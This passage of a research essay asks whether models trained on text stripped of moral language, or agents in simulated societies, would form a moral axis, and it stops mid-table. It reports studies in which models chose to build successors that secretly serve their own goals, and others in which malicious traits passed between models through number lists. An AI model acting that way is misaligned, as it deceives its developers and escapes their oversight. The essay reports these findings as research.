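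Moral content is also much harder to delete than a grammatical construction. Software can recognise a subject with a phrase attached by its form, but "he left her there" could mean that he abandoned her or that he dropped her off at the station. Moral judgment runs through whole stories, rather than appearing only in certain sentences as a construction does, and is often the reason for telling them.

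### A plan for a model that has never read about consciousness

The closest worked plan concerns consciousness, another concept that is hard to delete. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 podcast, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI raised a question he credited to his colleague Ilya Sutskever: would something like consciousness still emerge in a model trained on text that never mentioned it? An ordinary chatbot that claims to have experiences may be repeating what people write about theirs, but this model would have no such text to repeat.

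In 2026 two authors published an online proposal to run the test. They would like to train a trillion-parameter model, copying most of the design of the Chinese model Kimi K2, and estimate that the computing would cost $3 million to $30 million. Philosophers would help decide which kinds of text to remove. Language models and other tools would find that text, and an independent tester would try to sneak passages about consciousness past the filter. The authors expect the filtering to cost about $30,000 for a first dataset and $1 million for the full one. They would publish the removed text along with the filtered corpus so that others could check both.

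People disagree about how large the models need to be. The authors rely on Anima Labs, a group that studies the behaviour of language models, which holds that interesting kinds of introspection need at least 70 billion parameters. One commenter expected useful results at about 30 billion, and another thought the 70 billion figure was one member's opinion and not the group's. A third had already trained models with about 3 billion parameters and planned final ones with about 8 billion. This researcher had spent a month on the filters alone, fearing that someone would later find an obvious passage about consciousness in the corpus, and hoped to publish preliminary results within weeks. As of December 2026, no results from these runs appear to be public.

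Models may develop a moral axis at a smaller size than they need for introspection. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* found a component shared by different moral concerns in a 1-billion-parameter model, though that model was trained on ordinary text.

Several commenters doubted that any filter could work, because fiction constantly connects what people say to what they privately want, remember or hide. Deleting every such passage would leave a strange corpus and a model that might not understand the researchers' questions, while deleting fewer would leave the concept in the text under other names. Either way, the model's answers might show only what the filter had removed and what it had kept. Removing the concept after training doesn't seem to be an alternative, because methods that make a finished model forget facts reportedly do not work on concepts.

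Researchers also could not ask the model whether it is conscious, because its training data would not contain the word. The researcher with the smaller models plans to look instead for odd intuitions that people have about experience, such as that what looks red to one person might look green to another. People have similar intuitions about morality. They usually think it is worse to break one cup on purpose than five by accident. A researcher could describe both events to a filtered model and see which one it predicts would end a friendship.

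The proposal's most useful idea for studying moral concepts is to train another model as a control, using the same methods but filtering out a different concept. Commenters proposed love as that concept, and one argued that this experiment should come first. If love came back about as easily as consciousness, the result would mostly reflect how models fill gaps in their training text and would reveal little about consciousness.

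A control concept for morality should be about as common as moral language and as widely scattered through the corpus. Love is a reasonable choice, except that many love stories involve moral themes such as loyalty and betrayal. Humour might be better, because a filter could delete the word "funny", the jokes and the laughter but leave funny events, such as people slipping on ice. Another twin model should be trained on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random, to show how much damage comes from training on less text.

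### What to delete, and what to leave

Consider this invented passage:

*Tom stole the widow's coal. It was a cruel thing to do. The neighbours despised him, a magistrate fined him, and for weeks he was too ashamed to pass her door.*

An experimenter could remove its moral content in stages, each of which includes the ones before:

| Stage | What it removes here | What still marks the act as wrong |
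|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "It was a cruel thing to do"; "stole" becomes "took" | Contempt, the fine and shame |
| Praise and blame | "The neighbours despised him" | The fine and shame |
| Law and punishment | "a magistrate fined him" | Shame |
| Guilt | "he was too ashamed to pass her door" | Nothing |

Only "Tom took the widow's coal" remains after all four stages. Even this sentence has a trace of moral meaning, because "the widow's" implies that the coal belonged to her.

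Suppose the original text had gone on to say that nobody would sell Tom bread the next day. If the filter treats this as punishment and removes it, along with every similar reaction, almost nothing left in the corpus depends on whether an act was right or wrong. A moral concept would then not help a model predict the corpus, so it would be unsurprising if the model didn't form one. If the filter leaves the reactions in, the concept would help the model predict them, but the model would have to form it without being given a word for it.

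The second version is the better experiment. It deletes verdicts, institutions and guilt but keeps what victims and bystanders do next. If the model still represented robbery, betrayal and broken promises at one end of a single direction and acts of kindness at the other, moral vocabulary could not be the source of that direction. The direction could still come from human behaviour, so the result would support only the modest reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

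The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep phrases like "good soup" and "a bad saw". Keeping them gives the model an evaluative axis with no moral content. The experimenter could extract a direction from these phrases alone, then check whether a description of a man being pushed into a river scores lower on it than one of a man slipping in. The harm is the same in both, so a difference would suggest that the model had extended "bad" from objects to conduct without human instruction.

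Replacing deleted words with a blank would be a mistake. If the blank replaced only words of condemnation, it would often appear after descriptions of thefts and beatings, and the model would learn it as a new word for "wrong". Using the same blank for words of praise too would be safer, but the model would still learn from it which acts people judge.

### How much gets through a good filter

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* shows how to filter a corpus of normal size. To keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, the researchers made a list of blocked terms and sent any document containing at least two of them to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. They then trained matched models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered versions of 550 billion tokens. A list of moral terms would send nearly every story to the classifier, so the filtering would depend mostly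 on the classifier's decisions.

Even a very accurate filter would leave a lot of moral language in a large corpus. If 5% of a 500-billion-token corpus were moral language, a filter that caught 99.9% of it would miss 25 million tokens, or about 25 times the length of the King James Bible. This leakage could be the whole source of the result, unlike leakage in a corpus of old books. One remedy is to train several models with different known amounts of moral text put back in. If the axis grew steadily weaker as the amount approached zero, leakage would probably explain whatever remained.

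The test can also reintroduce the concept. Models trained on filtered text can still use the removed information when a prompt supplies it, so a question that explains what "cruel" means would partly undo the filtering.

### Changing what models read about AI systems

No published study appears to have trained a model on text stripped of moral language. The closest experiments changed related content and measured how the models behaved. *Alignment Pretraining* mainly tested whether training a model on text about treacherous machines makes it act treacherously.

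The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out documents discussing AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, including news articles, research papers and film plots. AI systems facing serious decisions chose badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

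The researchers then addressed each model as an AI and gave it dilemmas with two options. In one, it could build a successor that followed its developers' specification, or one that secretly served its own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the dilemmas, while the other 1,503 had no matching documents. These are the rates at which the models chose the worse option:

| Training text | Dilemmas with matching documents | Other dilemmas |
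|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI systems added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI systems added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the first and third models had little preference either way. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. The model trained without any discussion of AI may have drawn on how honest and cooperative people behave, although the better options may also just have been more natural English.

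The good examples still had an effect after all four models had the same instruction and safety training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read them chose the worse option 9% of the time, compared with 21% for the model that had read about badly behaved AI systems and 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The bad examples also led to better results than ordinary text, and *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that a model which has learned to represent bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Similarly, *synthetic persona pretraining alignment from token zero* found that filtering out harmful content consistently made models less safe. An experiment on moral concepts should likewise keep descriptions of harm in its corpus, because a model that has read only about kindness has nothing to contrast it with.

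The evidence suggests that the documents taught the models how AI characters behave rather than anything about morality. When the researchers added the documents only in a short final stage of training, the base models changed even more, to 1% with good examples and 74% with bad ones. About 500 million tokens at that stage could easily teach a model what kind of character an AI is, but hardly a new concept of honesty. The good examples also made little difference on a general personality test. The researchers also rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast machine companion, but these had much less effect than short documents about specific dilemmas.

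A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that the content of the documents matters more than when the model reads them, and proposed testing this by giving the same documents to a finished model. The results from the final stage give the guess some support. However, the study had the resources for only one run of each model, and choosing between two written options is a limited measure of how a model behaves.

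The four models probably have nearly the same moral axis even though they make different choices. The researchers released the models, so anyone could extract the axes and compare them. A match would show that a model's moral concepts can stay the same while its predicted conduct changes a great deal. That would be a reason not to infer one from the other in models trained on more unusual corpora.

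### Stories written by language models

In principle, an invented corpus needs no filter because the experimenter decides what goes into it. It can also be small. For TinyStories (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short tales using words that a child of three or four would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters trained on these tales could write simple, coherent stories. Kocur's 107-million-parameter Polish model was less coherent, but it was trained on the full vocabulary of nineteenth-century newspapers.

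Such text is also cheap to produce. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) describes three million moral fables that open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters generated from templates for a total of $405.

Neither corpus is free of human morality, since fables are written to teach morals and children's stories are full of sharing and saying sorry. An experimenter could instead ask a language model for tales about creatures with no idea of right and wrong, but the model would still have learned from human text how events follow one another. If one creature takes another's food, the second might go quiet, a third might come to help, or the first might look back. Which of these happens in the tale would tend to follow the human stories the model was trained on. A new model trained on the tales could then learn human morality indirectly, even if they contained no moral words.

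### Traits that pass through number sequences

A model can pass on a trait to another model through text unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students then named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Malicious behaviour spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

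The effect depended on the two models sharing an origin. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose a + b determines which numbers it writes, and b alone determines the strength of its preference for owls. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0). Training the teacher to prefer owls moves it to (0, 1), which also changes its number output from 0 to 1. The student is then trained to output 1 as well. Since a and b affect that output equally, training raises both by the same amount, and the student ends up at (0.5, 0.5). It now matches the teacher's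 number output and has half the teacher's preference for owls. In a student with a different origin, other weights would control the preference for owls, and copying the numbers would not change them.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which later work suggests is often small. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA retrains a model with less computation by keeping the original weights fixed and adjusting only a small correction to them. The size of that correction is called its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change all the weights.

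The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standard opening prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the opening prompt was empty. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of the training method. They could not check this for the GPT models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its retraining service.

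A twin trained from random weights should be safe from this effect, because it does not share a starting point with the model that wrote its corpus and training changes all its weights. The risk is greater if an experimenter saves money by retraining an existing model on stories that model wrote. For a twin trained from scratch, the main problem is still that the events in the stories follow human patterns.

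### A simulated society put into sentences

To avoid that problem, researchers can generate the corpus without a language model, using a simulation to produce events and a fixed grammar to describe them. The simulation tracks where some simple creatures are, how much food they have and what they have seen. Each event has a type, and the grammar has one sentence pattern for each type.

Imagine creatures that live on roots. They can dig for them, ask for them, give them away or take them from each other, and a creature that sees another take a root becomes less willing to share with it. A short stretch of the simulation might look like this:

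| Event | Sentence |
|---|---|
| dig(Bel, root) | Bel digs up a root. |
| take(Oru, root, Bel) | Oru takes a root from Bel. |
| see(Nim, Oru) | Nim sees Oru. |
| ask(Oru, Nim), refuse | Oru asks Nim for a root. Nim keeps it. |
| ask(Bel, Nim), give | Bel asks Nim for a root. Nim gives it. |

The text never includes a word like "steal" or "unfair". A model that starts from random weights would have no human associations with "takes" either, and the grammar could use a made-up word instead.

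The experimenter can calculate how useful a moral distinction is in this world. Suppose that half of all requests to witnesses come from creatures they have seen taking roots, and that witnesses grant 20% of those requests and 80% of the others. A model that ignores past behaviour can only predict that half of all requests will succeed. The uncertainty about an event with probability p, measured in bits, is

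H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.72 bits at either 20% or 80%. Keeping track of who has taken roots therefore saves the model 0.28 bits per request. If witnesses did not care about taking, it would save nothing. By changing the percentages, an experimenter could find out how useful the distinction has to be before a direction for it appears.

A moral axis has to cover many kinds of conduct, so a direction for taking roots is not enough. The simulation would also need other harms, such as breaking shelters or sending someone the wrong way to water, as well as kind acts. Filtered-corpus training would work far better here than on human text, because every sentence comes from a known event and the deletion would be complete. For example, the corpus could describe creatures breaking shelters and the owners lying in the rain, but never show a shelter-breaker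 asking a witness for food. If the model still predicted that the witness would refuse, it would have grouped breaking shelters with taking roots without being shown that witnesses refuse both.

Creatures in an invented world might avoid anyone with a fever as well as thieves. If the model used the same direction for both, that direction would represent outcasts in general rather than wrongdoers.

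The experiment could need little computing power. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs 200 million tokens, or about 25 million sentences of eight tokens each. An ordinary computer could generate that many sentences. No published study appears to have looked for a moral axis in a model trained on such a corpus.

This design's weakness is that a person has to write the rules. A rule that witnesses refuse to share with takers expresses a human moral idea, even in computer code, so a model that learned it would have recovered the designer's morality from events instead of from moral language. Removing that influence as well would require letting the creatures work out for themselves how to treat one another.

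## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn from each other without text

A designer can let the creatures learn by trial and error instead of giving them rules. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that it collects more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in the same environment, so each one's reward depends on what the others do. The agents can start from random weights and learn without processing any text.

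AlphaZero learned chess in much the same way, but one chess player's win is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain from cooperating. Moral rules mostly concern situations where interests partly conflict and partly coincide, and researchers have built simple games with that structure.

### Social dilemmas that take many steps

The best-known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

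People seldom cooperate by making a single choice. A village conserves its fishery through thousands of small decisions over many years. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, a game of many steps in which "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. To check whether a game qualifies, researchers pair cooperative and defecting policies in every combination and average the total rewards. R is the reward for each of two cooperators and P for each of two defectors. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator S. The game is a dilemma if

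R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation the best arrangement for the pair. The last gives players a reason to defect, which is greed if T > R and fear of exploitation if P > S.

### Twelve agents and an orchard

The harvest game is a good example. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents on a grid with patches of apples. Each agent sees the part of the map in front of it as coloured pixels. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. Its only reward comes from collecting apples. An empty spot can regrow its apple, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

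| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |

Agents that leave some apples in a patch can keep harvesting indefinitely, but if one takes the last apple, no agent can harvest there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The beam removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward, but the target misses a chance to collect apples and the shooter spends time aiming.

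An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. In a group of twelve, the agents wandered at random for about the first 900 games, and apples stayed plentiful. They then became efficient harvesters and stripped the orchard about halfway through each game, until they were collecting less than half as many apples as before. After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

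The agents learned to shoot each other with a beam, at first only when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful too. Because some agents were always out of play, the rest could not strip the orchard. Someone who saw only the apple count might wrongly conclude that the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents kept running out of apples.

### Scarcity, group size and the power to exclude

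Leibo and colleagues varied scarcity in a two-player apple game with a similar beam. Agents fired more often when apples took longer to regrow and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive. So were agents with larger networks, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative. Larger networks seem to help with whichever strategy is harder to learn, so more capable agents don't reliably become kinder or crueller.

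Group size matters because a harvester gets the whole apple but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth, and that part shrinks as the group grows. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a version of the harvest game and added players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept their orchards alive in all five training runs, whereas groups of five to seven ate all the apples and were left with none.

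Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to guard a small territory and harvest it sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, which generally stripped the rest of the map. In another experiment, every agent had a beam, but the map had walled areas with one entrance each. Incomes became more unequal because an agent that learned early to defend an area could take most of the apples. In both experiments, agents used the beam to keep rivals away from apples, so the results resemble private property more than punishment of greed.

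### Rules that agents learn to enforce

In other experiments, researchers supply a rule and study whether agents learn to enforce it. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents ate 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries and had no easy way to tell which one had poisoned it.

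The agents also had a punishing beam, which cost its user 20 points and its target 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

| Condition | Berries that mark the eater | Result of punishing a marked agent |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | No agent is ever marked |
| Useful rule | The poisonous one | The punisher gains 15 points overall |
| Useful and silly rules | The poisonous one and a harmless one | The punisher gains 15 points overall |

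A mark changed how an agent looked to the others. Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the useful rule, they first learned to punish marked agents and then to avoid the berry that got them punished. They avoided the poison better when the silly rule was added. In a comparison of 30 populations, groups with both rules earned significantly more than groups with only the useful rule in the third and fourth tenths of training, but not by the end. Groups with both rules also permanently stopped punishing unmarked agents, while some groups with only the useful rule started again.

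Chasing and hitting an offender takes skill, and the silly rule gave the agents more offenders to practise on. The idea came from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which uses a formal model to show that groups with more silly rules do better if those rules impose no burden. In related work, such rules helped by giving members more chances to see whether their group enforced its rules.

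This result is informative about enforcement but not about where moral rules come from. Köster and colleagues wrote the rules, made offenders visible and rewarded agents for punishing them, and they acknowledge that they did not show norms emerging. The useful rule is also a matter of prudence, since the poison harms only the agent that eats it. An agent that hasn't learned what the poison does has no reason to distinguish between the two forbidden berries. A direction in its hidden states that separated forbidden from permitted berries would therefore represent punishment rather than harm.

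### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the content of the rules open. Each agent had a classifier, trained on a public record of who had zapped whom and in what situation. It estimated the probability that the group would disapprove of what another agent had been doing. The agent then received an extra reward for punishing in line with the estimate:

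- zapping an agent when the estimate was at least 50%: +α
- zapping an agent when the estimate was below 50%: −β
- not zapping: 0

In the main experiments, β was twice α. In one game, agents planted red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster as its share of the field increased, so everyone gained if the group settled on a single colour. Half of the agents got double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Planting also took time that an agent could have spent eating, so each had an incentive to leave the planting to others.

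Across 20 training runs, agents with the classifier usually settled on a dominant colour and collected more reward than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalty for being zapped. Their zapping became more consistent but not less frequent, so it was easier to learn what would provoke it. A second game, in which agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean from a river, gave similar results over ten runs.

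Some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue and punish other behavior early in training, the classifiers learned that pattern and the extra reward strengthened it. So agents with the same design in the same environment ended up with different norms, some of which were worse for everybody.

The agents shared a distinction between approved and disapproved conduct only because Vinitsky and colleagues had built it into them. The group's history determined which conduct fell into each category. In an experiment on moral concepts, the distinction would have to form without a dedicated classifier.

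Learning a norm by observing others is also hard for models trained on a great deal of text about norms. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in small simulated communities with arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by. The best model finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of tests. The models learned something from sanctions against themselves but little from sanctions against others, even though every sanction was public.

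### Why several norms can be stable

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses mathematically which norms can last. The main example is two drivers approaching a crossing, each of whom sees a red or green light. Suppose each driver gets 3 points if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1.

In this analysis, a norm specifies what a driver should do at each light and what to expect from the other driver. There are four possible rules for responding to two lights, so there are 16 possible norms, but only some are worth following. Suppose that drivers stop at red, and that when one driver sees red, the other also sees red with probability q. Stopping then earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and going earns 4q, so stopping is at least as good as going only if q is no more than one half.

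If exactly one driver sees red each time, stopping at green and going at red works just as well as the reverse. No driver has a reason to switch from either norm if everybody else follows it.

Agents do not always find such a solution. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a crossing game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Players lost points for changing speed, gained 50 for crossing first and lost heavily in a collision. From 3,456 interactions among 96 people, the researchers extracted three principles: the likely outcome should become clear early, one party should yield when the other claims priority, and the party with an advantage in position or speed should usually go first.

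When an artificial player followed these principles, it and its human partners together scored nearly four times as much as people partnered with a baseline player that did not, and 43% more than pairs of people. The principles also worked when the researchers used them as reward terms in reinforcement learning. Agents trained on the task reward alone performed poorly.

This counts against the idea that agents will develop useful norms whenever a task rewards them. But it is only one task, and another learning algorithm or longer training might have done better. The norms are also closer to traffic conventions than to morality. The rule about advantages seems to settle which of the two players should yield, as a traffic light does. Without it, copies of the same policy scored worse against each other because nothing assigned them different roles.

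### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a game that shows fairness can have more than one stable alternative. Two players each demand 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of a cake. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose members of a large population meet at random, and let m be the share that demands 1/3 (the modest players) and g the share that demands 2/3 (the greedy players). Modest players always get 1/3. Those who demand half succeed unless they meet a greedy player, so they average (1 − g)/2. Greedy players succeed only against modest ones and average 2m/3. The table shows what each kind of player would earn in two populations:

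| Population | Demanding 1/3 | Demanding 1/2 | Demanding 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half demand 1/3, half demand 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Equal division is stable because a newcomer who makes any other demand earns less. The mixed population is also stable, because its two groups earn the same and a newcomer who demands half earns less than either. If the greedy group grew to 60%, its members would average 0.27 of a cake and the group would shrink again. The mixed population is wasteful, though, since everyone averages a third of a cake when they could all have half.

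The outcome a population reaches depends on its starting mix of strategies. In the usual model, called replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. If every starting mix is equally likely, numerical solutions show that about 72% lead to equal division and 28% to the mixed population. The proportions depend on the details of the game. In simulations by Skyrms and Jason McKenzie Alexander, players could demand any number of slices out of ten, and about 62% of starting mixes led to equal division.

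Equal division would do better still if players mostly met others who made the same demand. Two players who demand half get half each, whereas two modest players get a third each and two greedy players get nothing.

So similar pressures need not produce the same norm, and finding equal division in one trained group would not show that every group would reach it. The game also does not require a concept of fairness. In the mixed population, a player would benefit from knowing whether its next partner is greedy or modest, but a label for "unfair" would give it no further advantage.

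### From conduct to concepts

Even cooperative agents may have no single concept that covers harm, cheating and theft. An agent in the harvest game could preserve the orchard by never taking the last apple in a patch, and avoid fights by staying away from armed rivals. Its network might store these as unrelated rules.

Researchers have found some social information in the hidden states of such agents. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), agents had to spread out over several spots on a map, and a linear probe could predict the other agents' goals from one agent's hidden states. Jaderberg (2018) reports in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* that agents trained to play capture the flag from pixels and game points had learned to represent high-level knowledge about the game.

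Other researchers train concepts into the agents. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents learned to estimate labelled concepts, such as position, orientation and strategy, and used the estimates to choose their actions. The researchers could then overwrite an estimate and see how the agent's play changed. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) used the same kind of intervention in a team game and found that one teammate was probably attacking and the other defending.

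The probe for goals is the most relevant precedent, because those agents had learned to represent another agent's goal without labels. An agent would also need this information, among other things, to tell deliberate harm from an accident. But goals and roles are morally neutral. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether such agents represent different kinds of wrongdoing along a single direction.

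The test could use pairs of events like these, with an agent that only watches:

| Kind of conduct | Worse event | Better event |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | An agent eats the last apple in a patch | It eats one apple of many |
| Attack | An agent fires at one that is harvesting | It fires at an empty square |
| Free-riding | An agent eats while others clean the river | It cleans first and then eats |
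| Theft | An agent takes an apple from another's store | It takes an apple from a tree |

The researcher would fit a probe to the watching agent's hidden states for three kinds of conduct and test it on the fourth. The probe should still work there if the agent has learned a moral axis. If the agent has learned separate habits for orchards and fights, the probe would do well on the first three kinds but poorly on the fourth.

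The watching agent must not lose anything itself, or the probe may detect only the watcher's own losses. The patch could be behind a wall that the watcher can never cross. The researcher should also include losses that no agent caused, such as apples dying of disease, to check that the direction responds to conduct rather than to loss alone.

Colour cues could easily spoil the test. Köster and colleagues changed the colour of offenders, and in the games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, agents that had just eaten turned grey. In such games, a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting colour. The researcher would have to remove these marks or assign them at random, so that the watcher could judge an agent only by what it had done.

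### Social worlds unlike the human one

Like people, agents in these games compete for food, can put one another out of action and meet repeatedly. Changing these conditions would show which parts of morality depend on them.

If agents could not hurt one another, a norm against violence would have no purpose. They also could not enforce other norms by harming violators, as with the punishing beam in the berry game, though they could still punish by refusing to share or trade. If nothing an agent did could affect the others, they would have no use for social norms.

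For creatures that shared all their offspring, evolution would reward only the success of the whole group. Willis and colleagues studied a form of reward sharing that can represent this. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

R′ᵢ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

If s = 1/n, every agent ends up with the same reward. Taking an apple from another agent's store then changes nobody's final reward, so norms about property and fair shares lose their purpose. Destroying the apple still lowers everyone's reward, so a norm against waste could survive. In practice, some agents trained on a shared reward become idle, because the learning algorithm cannot easily attribute that reward to the agents whose work produced it.

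Agents can behave as if they had common interests without sharing all their rewards equally. In one of the seven-player games, the group's average total was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%. At 29%, an agent still valued its own apples two and a half times as much as any other agent's.

Agents that never met twice could not return favours or retaliate later. *CoopEval* (2026) notes that independent learners tend to defect in dilemmas they play only once. Gratitude and promises without outside enforcement would be of little use to such agents. Reputation might still matter if strangers could look up what an agent had done, as they could in the public record of zaps. *CoopEval* also studies mechanisms, such as a mediator, that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents that meet only once.

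Each change would probably remove some norms and leave others. Human morality combines rules against violence, theft, broken promises and unfair shares, and an agent from one of these worlds might need only one or two of them. A direction that covered all four would be surprising in such an agent, because the agent's experience would give it no reason to group them.

### Whether the reward already contains the answer

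Designers may be putting morality into these agents through the reward. This is a serious problem, because small changes to the reward can produce almost any kind of conduct. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) ranked whole rounds of the harvest game by a measure of the group's behaviour, then trained a model to predict rewards from those comparisons. By changing only that measure, they steered the agents towards sustainability, equality or peace. If an experimenter rewards agents for peace, their peacefulness is no evidence that other minds would value peace.

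Some designers add concern for others more directly. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, report that ordinary independent learners fail to cooperate in the harvest game, in a river-cleaning game and in a game where some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can leave. The paper's agents learned to predict their own rewards and then used those predictions to estimate how others were faring, rather like a person imagining being in someone else's place. An extra term in the learning process took these estimates into account, for example by penalising inequality. These agents cooperated in all three games, but the most productive groups often left one member with almost nothing.

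The studies differ in how much their designers supplied:

| Study | What the designers supplied | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Apples and a beam | To shoot rivals and guard territory |
| Köster and colleagues | Rules, visible offenders and payment for punishing them | To punish offenders and then to comply |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A motive to punish as the group does | Which conduct to punish |
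| Mohamed and colleagues | Concern for how others fare | To cooperate |
| Caftory and colleagues | A measure of good group behaviour | To do well on that measure |

Designers gave the agents that developed something like a norm a motive to enforce it. Agents rewarded only for apples developed territories and shot frequently. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the experiments whose results look most like morality.

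Some of these experiments are still useful. Every learner needs some goal, and rewarding an agent for apples does not teach it that theft is wrong. Evolution also gave humans hunger, pain and attachment to their children before any of them had a moral theory. A reward can also leave part of the outcome open. In the planting game, the reward did not determine which colour a group would settle on, so the choice of blue came from the agents' own history.

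A fairer test would reward agents only for food and survival, and vary the payoffs and the map across many worlds. Researchers could let the reward function evolve to find out whether concern for others can arise without a designer adding it. Each agent would start with random weights for how much it values its own food and its neighbours' food, and how much it dislikes having more or less than they do. Agents that survived longer would pass their weights on with small changes. The designers would still decide what it took to survive, but selection would determine whether the agents came to care about one another.

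## A complete experiment: corpora, controls and predicted results

The training text for a language model could also come from simulated creatures that learn for themselves how to treat one another. The designer would decide only what keeps them alive, and reinforcement learning would shape their behavior. A fixed grammar would turn the record of that behavior into sentences, and a model would train on those sentences, starting from random weights. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but most of its parts have precedents, and a small laboratory could afford the computing.

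*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the nearest precedent, trained models from scratch on two constructed worlds. This made it possible to set how similar the subjects in a world were and what the models read in pretraining, which is hard to do with natural language. Emergent misalignment followed the same general pattern in these models as in ordinary ones.

A simulation avoids introducing human morality into the corpus. Text written by another language model would be easier to obtain, but it would bring human morality with it. For example, *It's All Training* (2026) describes models with as few as 56 million parameters that learned entirely from synthetic text, but all of that text was derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

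### Fifteen corpora

The experiment needs invented worlds, human text for comparison, and several controls:

| Corpora | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Invented worlds with stakes, where creatures can help and harm each other | 4 | To see whether a moral axis forms without human text |
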